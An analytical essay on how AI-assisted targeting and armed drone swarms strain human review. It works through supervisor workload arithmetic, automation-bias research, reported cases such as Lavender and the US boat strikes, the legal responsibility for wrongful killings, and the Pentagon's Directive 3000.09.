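Software has already reduced the number of people who work on targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

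The Pentagon is paying to extend this to drones. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million for software that lets troops direct swarms on land, at sea or in the air, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). In May, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Shield AI would supply software for the American LUCAS attack drones. Groups of these drones are supposed to manoeuvre together without human intervention, while a single operator controls any decision to strike. An Israeli manufacturer has demonstrated one operator controlling "multiple" aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The words "groups" and "multiple" don't specify whether one operator supervises three aircraft or thirty.

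Researchers give more definite ratios. *FleetScape* (2026) tested one pilot with 5, 10 and 15 civilian inspection drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which is about an offensive swarm, cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. Commanding a robot can mean only telling it where to go, so these ratios do not show how many lethal decisions one person could make properly.

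### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) proposed it as a measure of how much attention robots demand. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains how to calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

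Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a machine can run alone for nine minutes and each contact takes one minute, the operator can attend to nine other machines before the first needs her again, so she can run ten in total. This calculation gives an upper limit, and it assumes that the machines are identical and independent.

Having one person supervise many machines works reasonably well for inspection drones. *FleetScape* estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, and that a manual takeover after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal would take about 38 seconds. The pilot can see that the problem is over when the drone is back on course.

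A request to kill someone is different because the supervisor must learn enough to decide it correctly, and the fan-out formula doesn't measure whether she has. Suppose an armed patrol craft asks every half hour for permission to fire, and a careful review takes five minutes. Neglect time is then 25 minutes, and fan-out is 25 ÷ 5 + 1, or six craft. A commander who wants one supervisor to run 20 craft can cut the review to 90 seconds, since 28.5 ÷ 1.5 + 1 is 20. By this measure the arrangement becomes more than three times as efficient, because interaction time measures only how long the supervisor spends on each request.

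Some of the review also can't go faster, because the supervisor may have to wait for an analyst to call back, the aircraft to make a lower pass, or a boat's crew to answer the radio.

Lethal decisions also arrive in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independence. Craft that patrol the same waters react to the same events. When a fishing fleet leaves harbour before dawn, a dozen patrol craft may send requests within a few minutes, after hours of sending none. An operator's average workload does not show these surges. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one operator helping ten laboratory robots would be busy for between 9 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warned that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A laboratory robot can pause until the operator is free, but a boat keeps moving while a drone holds its fire.

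Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how waiting affects fan-out, the number of drones one person can control. Twelve people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The researchers recorded how long drones waited while the operator dealt with another, and how long they waited because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Including these delays cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software.

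Problems that operators had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in fixing the future schedule that they neglected the drones that needed attention now. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment shows that a tool meant to reduce an operator's workload can also distract her.

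### Forty requests an hour

In a hypothetical example, one supervisor is responsible for 20 armed craft, and each sends her two requests per hour for permission to fire. She receives 40 requests an hour, so if she works without a pause, she has 90 seconds for each.

If a careful review takes five minutes, the supervisor can complete 12 in an hour, and 28 of the 40 requests get no review. Reviewing all 40 would take 200 minutes of work every hour. Three reviewers have only 180 minutes between them, so the job needs at least four.

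Four reviewers are the minimum on paper, but they would be busy for 83 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. The table uses a standard queueing model, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that reviews vary in length around an average of five minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
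|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 100% | Nearly all | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 1 minute |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 17 seconds |

A fifth reviewer therefore makes a large difference, although the simple calculation suggests that four are enough. If requests arrived in clusters, the waits would be longer than the table shows. If ten requests arrive together and each review takes exactly five minutes, four reviewers will not start on the last two for ten minutes. In that time, a boat travelling at 40 knots will have gone nearly seven nautical miles, and the picture that prompted the request will be out of date.

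In five minutes, a supervisor might be able to check a label against recent images or ask whether a cutter is nearby, but could rarely find out who is aboard.

### When silence counts as consent

The supervisor has no time to review 28 of the requests. Those attacks go ahead if she is on the loop, but not if she is in the loop.

Suppose that a quarter of the requests are for illegal attacks, that the same is true of the 12 requests the supervisor reviews, and that she catches every illegal one she reviews. For a veto system, suppose also that she finishes each review before the craft fires.

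| Result of 40 requests in an hour | Craft need approval | Craft fire unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks after review | 9 | 9 |
| Attacks without review | 0 | 28 |
| Unlawful attacks | 0 | 7 |
| Lawful attacks that do not happen | 21 | 0 |

The same supervisor does the same work in both columns, and a seller could truthfully advertise both systems as having human supervision. In the second column, it is also harder to say who is liable for the seven unlawful attacks, because the supervisor never looked at them.

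A real veto period might be far too short for a five-minute review. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator intervened within 30 seconds. A supervisor could not finish any of her reviews in that time. She could veto every attack first and examine it afterwards, but this would in effect be an approval system, with the added danger that she might miss a veto. Even this version, which should have produced the fewest queues, lost 36 per cent of its estimated capacity once the estimate included operators' lapses of attention.

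The argument for counting a supervisor's silence as consent is that otherwise 21 lawful attacks do not happen. In a war, some of those targets might go on to kill soldiers. But while a request to attack a suspected smuggler waits in the queue, he is still at sea and the craft can follow him. Under law-enforcement rules, very few of the 21 attacks would have been lawful.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

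The table assumes a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They can also reject correct output, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. An adviser then gave an opinion, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was correct.

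When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But these figures include people who correctly changed a wrong answer after good advice, so the rate of automation bias in the moderate group must be lower than 25 per cent.

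Kahn and colleagues later measured the bias more directly, by counting how often people followed an AI's wrong advice when they could have seen the right answer for themselves. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of the easier trials, and the cadets did so less often. Overall, cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as willing to change their answers if they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

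The researchers suggest that military education may help, but do not claim to have proved it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are confident in what they saw have less reason to take advice. If skill explains much of the difference, the cadets' advantage might shrink when they judge a blurred heat image that even an expert finds ambiguous.

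Results from other fields are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

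This is mildly reassuring about trained targeting staff. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may check it less closely. More accurate software could therefore make fewer mistakes while reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

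### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile system had to supervise automation under pressure. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents that killed three people.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to the system's automated tracking, partly to the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The machine's error came first, but the organisation had taught the people who might have stopped the accidents to rely on the machine.

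Two accidents show that trained soldiers can fail to catch a fatal error in a system they are there to supervise. They are not enough to estimate how often crews accept wrong advice, because that would require a count of all the times the system was right and all the times a crew overruled it.

### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that links people in Gaza to militant groups. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it and treated Lavender's output as equivalent to human analysis, according to an account on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Lavender reportedly produced about 37,000 potential targets in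 the early weeks of the war.

Israel's army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

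The dispute matters because the list had 37,000 names. One person could review them all in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. An army could put in that many hours, so the size of the list alone does not prove that officers rushed. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *The hyperwar is here*, point out that if even 10 per cent of the names were wrong, thousands of people would be on the list by mistake.

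Asaro gave the example of a man who delivers pizza to a Hamas office every week. He has regular contact with the group and may receive payments from it, so software that looks for associations could rank him as closely connected. In twenty seconds, a reviewer might be able to confirm that he is a man and that his name matches the file, but would not have time to discover that he delivers pizza.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem arose before the individual reviews. A commander who lowers the required confidence score adds thousands of names at once, and an officer who spends an hour on each file may still be applying a rule that lets too many names through.

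### One target every four minutes in Iran

US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. They struck 1,000 or more on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites the head of US Central Command, who said that AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

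The four-minute interval between strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can review targets at once. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock for all 38 days would have had 84 minutes for each target, and 200 would have had 14 hours. Planners had also chosen many fixed targets long before the war, and one review may have covered several buildings on the same base. To work out how long the reviews took, an investigator would need the number of reviewers and their records of when they opened and closed each file.

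Testimony is better evidence of overload than the average is. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as the time to intervene shrinks. The alerts that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab school strike are more specific evidence than these general warnings.

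Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, commanders will tend to treat review as a delay, even when they have enough staff for it.

### Spending the saved time on judgment

Automation could also give reviewers more time. Much of a five-minute review is spent finding information, such as an older satellite image, a list of nearby ships or a record of when someone last checked the target. Software can find these in seconds. Brennan quotes a US general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Learning about a missile battery sooner gives a pilot more time to decide what to do, without removing anyone's chance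 to object.

In the example of the 20 craft, suppose that software did two minutes of searching in each five-minute review. The 40 requests an hour would then need 120 minutes of human work instead of 200. Five reviewers could go back to spending five minutes on each request and use all of it for judgment. Or the military could keep the reviews at three minutes and raise the number of craft from 20 to 33, with the same five people as busy as before.

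In 2005, Crandall and colleagues took it for granted that operators would use the time freed by greater autonomy to manage more robots, asking "what better way to use this free time" there could be. That makes sense for a fleet of inspection robots, but with armed craft it means that every improvement in the software leads to more requests to fire, and reviewers get no more time for each one.

There is little sign so far that the time saved has been used to take more care. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the system had reduced it. The timing does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since other parts of the campaign could also have changed. But the finding is evidence against the claim that introducing such software is enough to protect civilians.

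For automation to improve judgment, a military would have to meet several conditions:

- it sets the number of machines by how long a careful review takes, with enough spare reviewers for clusters;
- a request that nobody has reviewed expires without an attack;
- reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments;
- they can consult evidence that did not come from the same system;
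- they can refuse without harming their careers, and someone checks how often they do.

An officer who never rejects a target may be using excellent software or may have stopped checking the targets it proposes. Supervisors could find out which by occasionally inserting a false target into an exercise.

The Cove proposes procedures of this kind, including a second reviewer for the riskiest strikes and a script of five questions for the legal officer. These include whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. The questions are good, but in the scenario that introduces them the commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has only 30 of those seconds to advise. That leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. If the commander can name something worth asking, the review is not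 finished, and the sensible response is to let the 90 seconds run out without authorising the strike.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee an adequate review either. At the pace of the boat strikes, a small staff could spend days reviewing each boat, but Hegseth's order, as reported, would never require them to ask who was aboard.

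## Who answers for an unlawful killing

Suppose a coastguard, in a country that is not at war, sends out 20 armed, uncrewed boats and has one supervisor watch them all. A boat may fire if someone on another vessel is about to shoot a person, unless the supervisor stops it within 30 seconds. At 3 a.m., the software on one boat mistakes a fisherman's gaff, a pole with a hook on the end, for a rifle pointed at his crewmate. The supervisor is dealing with two other alerts and does not stop the boat, which fires and kills all four men in the fishing crew. The manufacturer's tests had shown that the software sometimes made this mistake in the dark, and the company had sent the coastguard a summary of the results.

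The killings were arbitrary because the men threatened nobody and the coastguard had reason to know that its software might mistake them for gunmen. Who is to blame and who must pay compensation are separate questions.

### From the supervisor to the state

To convict the supervisor of murder, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that she meant the men to die or knew that they would. She did not know the boat was about to fire, so that charge fails. For manslaughter or neglect of duty, the prosecutor would have to prove only that she had a duty to stop the boat, was able to, and fell far short of what a careful supervisor would have done. In her defence, her lawyer would produce the log, which shows three alerts in half a minute. Either charge would probably succeed only if she had been asleep or watching a film.

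Her commander chose to have one person supervise 20 boats with 30 seconds to decide. A prosecutor would have to show that he knew, or should have known, that this might kill people, and that he could have prevented it. The test summary is the best evidence. If he read it and still sent the boats out at night, the case against him is strong. If a staff member filed it unread, he can claim that he relied on a certified system and a trained supervisor.

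A programmer who deliberately wrote software to kill fishermen would be guilty of murder. If no one intended the deaths, a prosecutor would have to prove gross negligence and show that one person's mistake caused them. This would be hard because hundreds of people may have worked on the software, and the error may come from the images used to train the model rather than a faulty line of code.

To win a case against the manufacturer, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the deaths. American companies also have a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A military supplier is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any danger it knew about and the government did not. This company sent its test results, so it would have a good chance of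 winning in an American court.

The minister approved the whole scheme. He would be guilty if he had ordered unlawful killings, as East German leaders did through their border policy. But the rule he signed allowed force only to save a life, and he may never have heard of the test. In many countries he would also have some immunity while in office.

The state can be liable even if none of these people is guilty. The coastguard is part of the state, so international law treats its actions as the state's own. The families would need to show only that the killing broke one of the state's obligations, and the coastguard's poor planning should be enough to show this. A violation would be harder to prove in a war, because many governments hold that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a violation. The families' main problem would be finding a court that could hear a claim against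 the state.

The test summary shifts much of the blame from the manufacturer to the coastguard. If nobody had run the test, everyone could say they had not known.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose a different outcome. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer sets the rules it follows and the operator decides when to use it. A machine that learns can change those rules after it leaves the factory, in ways neither can predict. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person meets the conditions for blame or legal liability.

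Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the system's limits, and a truly autonomous system will make choices they could not foresee. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine what the aircraft attacked. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considered using such weapons unethical.

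In the fishing case, the gap is smaller than either philosopher suggests. People can be to blame for a type of harm without predicting each instance of it. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park is at fault even though he could not have known whom it would bite. Likewise, the coastguard knew that its boats might mistake fishing gear for guns. Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine fails in a way that careful testing did not reveal.

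*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, argued that people who intended to commit a crime with an autonomous weapon would be criminally liable, but those who merely deployed one that went wrong usually would not. Civil claims would also be difficult because the US military and its contractors have immunity, defects in complex software are hard to prove, and suing from abroad is expensive. In its more recent report, Human Rights Watch adds that "black box" AI would make it even harder to convict an operator, because she could not understand the machine's behaviour.

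### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Military law already has a way to blame commanders for crimes that they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a military commander criminally responsible under these conditions:

- forces under his effective command and control committed a crime that the Court can try, because he failed to control them properly;
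- he knew about it or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known";
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.

The second condition is stricter for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

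*Mind the Gap* gives two reasons why a machine does not fit the role of subordinate. First, a commander is responsible for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one, and most international crimes require intent and knowledge, which the law recognises only in people. If an armed boat kills a fishing crew in wartime and no person intended it, the boat has committed no crime, so the commander cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. Second, the commander cannot discipline the boat or hand it over for trial.

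The supervisor is the commander's subordinate, but a prosecutor can use that to charge him only if she committed a crime. If she saw that the men were fishermen and let the boat fire, she may be guilty of a war crime, and the commander may be too if he should have known she would do it. If she missed the alert because she was overworked, probably no one below him committed a war crime, and a prosecutor would have to charge him for his own decision to send the boats out.

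Command responsibility works better for decision-support systems, since a person approves each attack. But The Cove points out that Australian commanders may have to answer for recommendations from an ally's software that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Such a commander could sincerely say he had no way of knowing the recommendation was wrong. A court would then have to decide whether he should have used the software at all.

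### Blame for the nearest operator

The people with the most power over a weapon may be the hardest to convict, but someone else may still be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

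One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and early accounts blamed the operators for not realizing this. A later case partly fits the pattern. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but her job was to monitor a car that almost never required her to intervene.

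The supervisor of the 20 boats is in a similar position. The log shows that she did not respond to an alert on her screen, which looks like negligence to anyone who reads only the log. The decision to give her 20 boats is in a staffing plan from the year before. A responsibility gap can therefore produce a scapegoat. If the law cannot hold the commander or the minister responsible, a government under pressure to punish someone can still blame the supervisor, because it has her name and the time of her mistake.

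### Recklessness, state liability and payment without fault

Many lawyers think the responsibility gap is exaggerated, because a person who deploys a weapon he cannot control is reckless. On this view, a commander who could not predict what an autonomous boat would do is at fault for sending it out anyway. National law can often cover such cases. Under US military law, for example, a death caused by culpable negligence is involuntary manslaughter. The ICC is a less promising venue, because its judges have generally required more than awareness of a risk. Sparrow anticipated the lawyers' argument. He thought it fair to hold a commander responsible for artillery shells that may land in the wrong place, but less fair the more a weapon chooses its own targets.

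The reply about recklessness is right for most realistic cases, including the fishing crew's. It doesn't cover a weapon that passed thorough tests, worked safely for years and then killed someone for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Blaming an individual for that death would be unjust, but the victim's family would still have lost someone.

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. She argued that war crimes law does not suit accidents because it is meant for people who act wilfully. Liability without fault has precedents. Under a 1972 treaty, a state pays for damage on the ground from its falling spacecraft, and the victims do not have to prove negligence.

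Her proposal would spare families from having to prove what a programmer or commander knew. It would also give the state, which chooses the weapons and pays for the tests, a financial reason to be careful. *Mind the Gap* objects that compensation without fault neither condemns a wrongdoer nor deters as well as punishment does. That objection is strong for deliberate killings, since a rich government could treat the payments as a cost of its policy, but weaker for accidents, where there may be no wrongdoer to condemn. The proposal also requires states to agree to be liable, and those most likely to use these weapons have little reason to agree.

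### The boat strikes in court

The US boat strikes are a useful test because they involve hardly any responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. People ordered the strikes, and the government announced who had ordered most of them. Yet 15 months after the first strike, no court has ruled on whether any of the killings was lawful.

The first lawsuit over a death is *Burnley v. United States*. The mother of Chad Joseph and the sister of Rishi Samaroo, the two Trinidadians killed on 14 October 2025, filed it in a federal court in Massachusetts in January 2026. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Burnley v. U.S* explains that they are suing under the Death on the High Seas Act, which allows claims for wrongful deaths at sea, and the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law, including extrajudicial killing. In June the United States (2026) asked the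 court to dismiss the complaint. According to Deslandes, the government argues that the families lack standing and that the Alien Tort Statute does not allow claims against the United States. The case was still pending at the beginning of December, Dominican Republic Post's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026) reports.

The judge may never consider whether the strike was lawful. As Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* explains, the families must first overcome sovereign immunity, which protects a government from lawsuits unless it has consented to them. They have a reasonable answer, because another statute, the Suits in Admiralty Act, gives that consent for many claims at sea. They must also persuade the judge that the case does not raise a "political question", meaning one that courts leave to the president and Congress.

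An earlier death at sea shows how serious these obstacles are. In May 2011, a US Navy ship on a NATO mission fired on a fishing vessel that Somali pirates had hijacked. The attack killed three pirates and the vessel's master, a hostage named Wu. The next day, the Navy sank the vessel with Wu's body still on board. His widow sued under the Death on the High Seas Act and two other maritime laws, but lost (*Tien Li-Shou Wu v. US*, 2015). According to a brief by the Department of Justice (2015), the appeals court held that her claim raised a political question because it challenged tactical and strategic decisions during a military engagement. The court also held that the government had not consented to such a claim.

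The Trinidadian families can distinguish their case from *Wu*. Wu's widow complained about how the Navy had fought pirates who were holding hostages. The families dispute whether there was any fight, and judges often decide whether the government had the legal power to act. *Wu* also does not bind a court in Massachusetts. But the government will argue that whether the country is at war is an even more political question than how a ship should deal with pirates.

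Suing the officials personally might not have helped. After a drone strike in Yemen, relatives of the dead sued individual US officials, arguing that the US could have attacked its targets away from civilians or had Yemeni officials arrest them. According to the D.C. Circuit (2017), the government used the Westfall Act to replace the officials with the United States as the defendant on most of the claims. The Act protects federal employees from paying damages for what they did at work. That is sensible after a traffic accident, but in a case about a killing it also means that the people who made the decision are no longer defendants on those claims. The courts then dismissed the relatives' case as a political question.

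Sixteen Ecuadorian fishermen filed the second lawsuit in Pittsburgh on 16 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026), they allege that American drones set their vessel on fire on 17 March, shortly after Ecuadorian officials had inspected it for three hours and cleared it. Two men suffered serious burns. The fishermen say that men on a ship with US flags then tied their hands, hooded them and held them for about a day. The Pentagon and SOUTHCOM had earlier denied involvement in the incidents with Ecuadorian fishing vessels, so the fishermen must first prove who attacked them. Their advantage over the families in Massachusetts is that the people who were aboard can testify.

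The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman killed on 15 September 2025, complained in December 2025 to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can investigate and publish findings but cannot force a government to comply. The Commission held a hearing in March 2026. Isacson and Walsh report that a State Department lawyer told the Commission it had no jurisdiction because the laws of war governed the strikes. To agree, the Commission would have had to accept the claim in a secret legal opinion that there was a war. In October, Dominican Republic Post's *Families of Trinidadian men killed in US boat strike demand accountability* (2026) described the complaint but mentioned no decision.

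The lawsuit over the legal opinion itself has gone further. The government asked Judge Engelmayer to withdraw an order requiring it to name everyone who had seen the opinion, arguing that the order violated the separation of powers. On 27 October, in *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), he called its arguments "baseless" and refused, though he let the government give the names to him alone. The dispute was still unresolved in late November. The list would also help a future prosecutor work out which officers had read the opinion and which had only heard that it existed.

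### Criminal charges and foreign courts

No public report shows that anyone faces charges over the strikes. Isacson and Walsh explain why charges would be difficult to bring in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and Trump could pardon his subordinates. Officers can also say that the Justice Department had assured them the strikes were legal, which makes criminal intent hard to prove. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, thinks this defence would fail for officers who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the department's opinion was based on false facts.

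US military manuals tell soldiers to disobey an order that is clearly illegal, such as an order to murder a civilian. But in November 2025 the top lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly advised that an officer who receives an illegal order should ask to retire rather than resign in protest. Retiring quietly may keep an officer out of the strikes, but it leaves the order in force and the public uninformed. Some junior officers asked military lawyers for written approval before taking part, apparently because they realized they might be the easiest people to prosecute.

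Three former government lawyers cited by Isacson and Walsh think the victims' own countries offer the best chance of justice. Many states can try people who kill their citizens abroad, and the time limits for prosecuting murder are long. Prosecutors in Colombia or Trinidad and Tobago could gather evidence now and wait until Trump leaves office. The United States has not joined the ICC, but the Court might have jurisdiction if a boat was registered in a member state, such as Ecuador. Registration could be difficult to prove for a small boat destroyed by a missile.

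Prosecutors would face these difficulties whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets. If a machine had, they would also have to prove what the people behind it knew.

### What an investigator would need

In the fishing case, most of the evidence about fault would be in files and computer logs.

| Record | What it could show | Whose liability it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor data, with times | What the men were doing, and whether a person could have recognised the gaff | Supervisor, programmer |
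| Software version, settings and a log of changes | Whether the boat followed its instructions, and who wrote them | Commander, programmer |
| Recording of the supervisor's screen and controls | Whether she saw the alert and had time to act | Supervisor, commander |
| Staffing plans and any objections to them | Who chose 20 boats and 30 seconds, and who warned against it | Commander, minister |
| Test results, and proof of who received them | Who knew about the defect, and when | Manufacturer, commander |
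| Orders and legal advice | What officials thought they were allowed to do | Commander, minister, state |
| Search for survivors and identification of the dead | Who died, and whether anyone tried to save them | State |

The Cove proposes that before a strike, the operator read out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. A review after the strike would record the model used, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. This would take little time and prevent later arguments about which software was running. But a score of 0.94 does not show what was in the images the model analysed, so the unit should also save the originals.

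If the military also keeps the exact model, investigators can run the same images through it again, then edit out the gaff and check whether it still detects a rifle. This test is impossible with a human gunner. An update that overwrites the old version would destroy this evidence, so the military would need to archive every version it uses, ideally with a body outside the chain of command so that nobody under investigation can alter or delete the files.

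Good records are of little use if no independent person can see them. The US government has video of the boat strikes and, if Rubio's account is right, a legal officer's decision on each one. But US judges normally rule on a request to dismiss a lawsuit before the two sides have to exchange evidence. If the government wins on immunity in *Burnley*, the families may lose without learning why SOUTHCOM chose that boat.

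## What the rules on human control require

Governments have rules, and are discussing others, about what people must do before a machine may kill someone. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", meaning that people must understand, limit and be able to stop each use of force. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard that does not specify how much human involvement each attack needs.

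### Directive 3000.09

The looser phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012. The current text took effect on 25 January 2023. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed that as the latest revision, and in June a Senate committee was working from the 2023 text. The defence secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

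The directive requires the military to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense because missile defence leaves far less time for approval than a patrol for smugglers does, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the standard. For example, an officer may think a supervisor has too many drones to watch, but the directive sets no maximum number.

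A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. The military must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The rules set no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a drone to patrol a whole sea for a month meets the time and area requirement if the drone stays within those limits.

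The directive is mainly meant to prevent accidents. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Under this definition, killing people the commander meant to kill is not an unintended engagement, even if the law protected them. The directive separately requires commanders and operators to obey the laws of war, and lawyers to check each new weapon against all applicable domestic and international law. Those safeguards depend on how the government interprets the law, and in the boat strikes it holds that it is at war with the smugglers.

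### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

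The directive exempts these weapons from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by "materiel", which normally means military equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel;
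- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against materiel.

No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets. The exemptions are less clear for a crewed boat, since the Pentagon could class an enemy gunboat as materiel.

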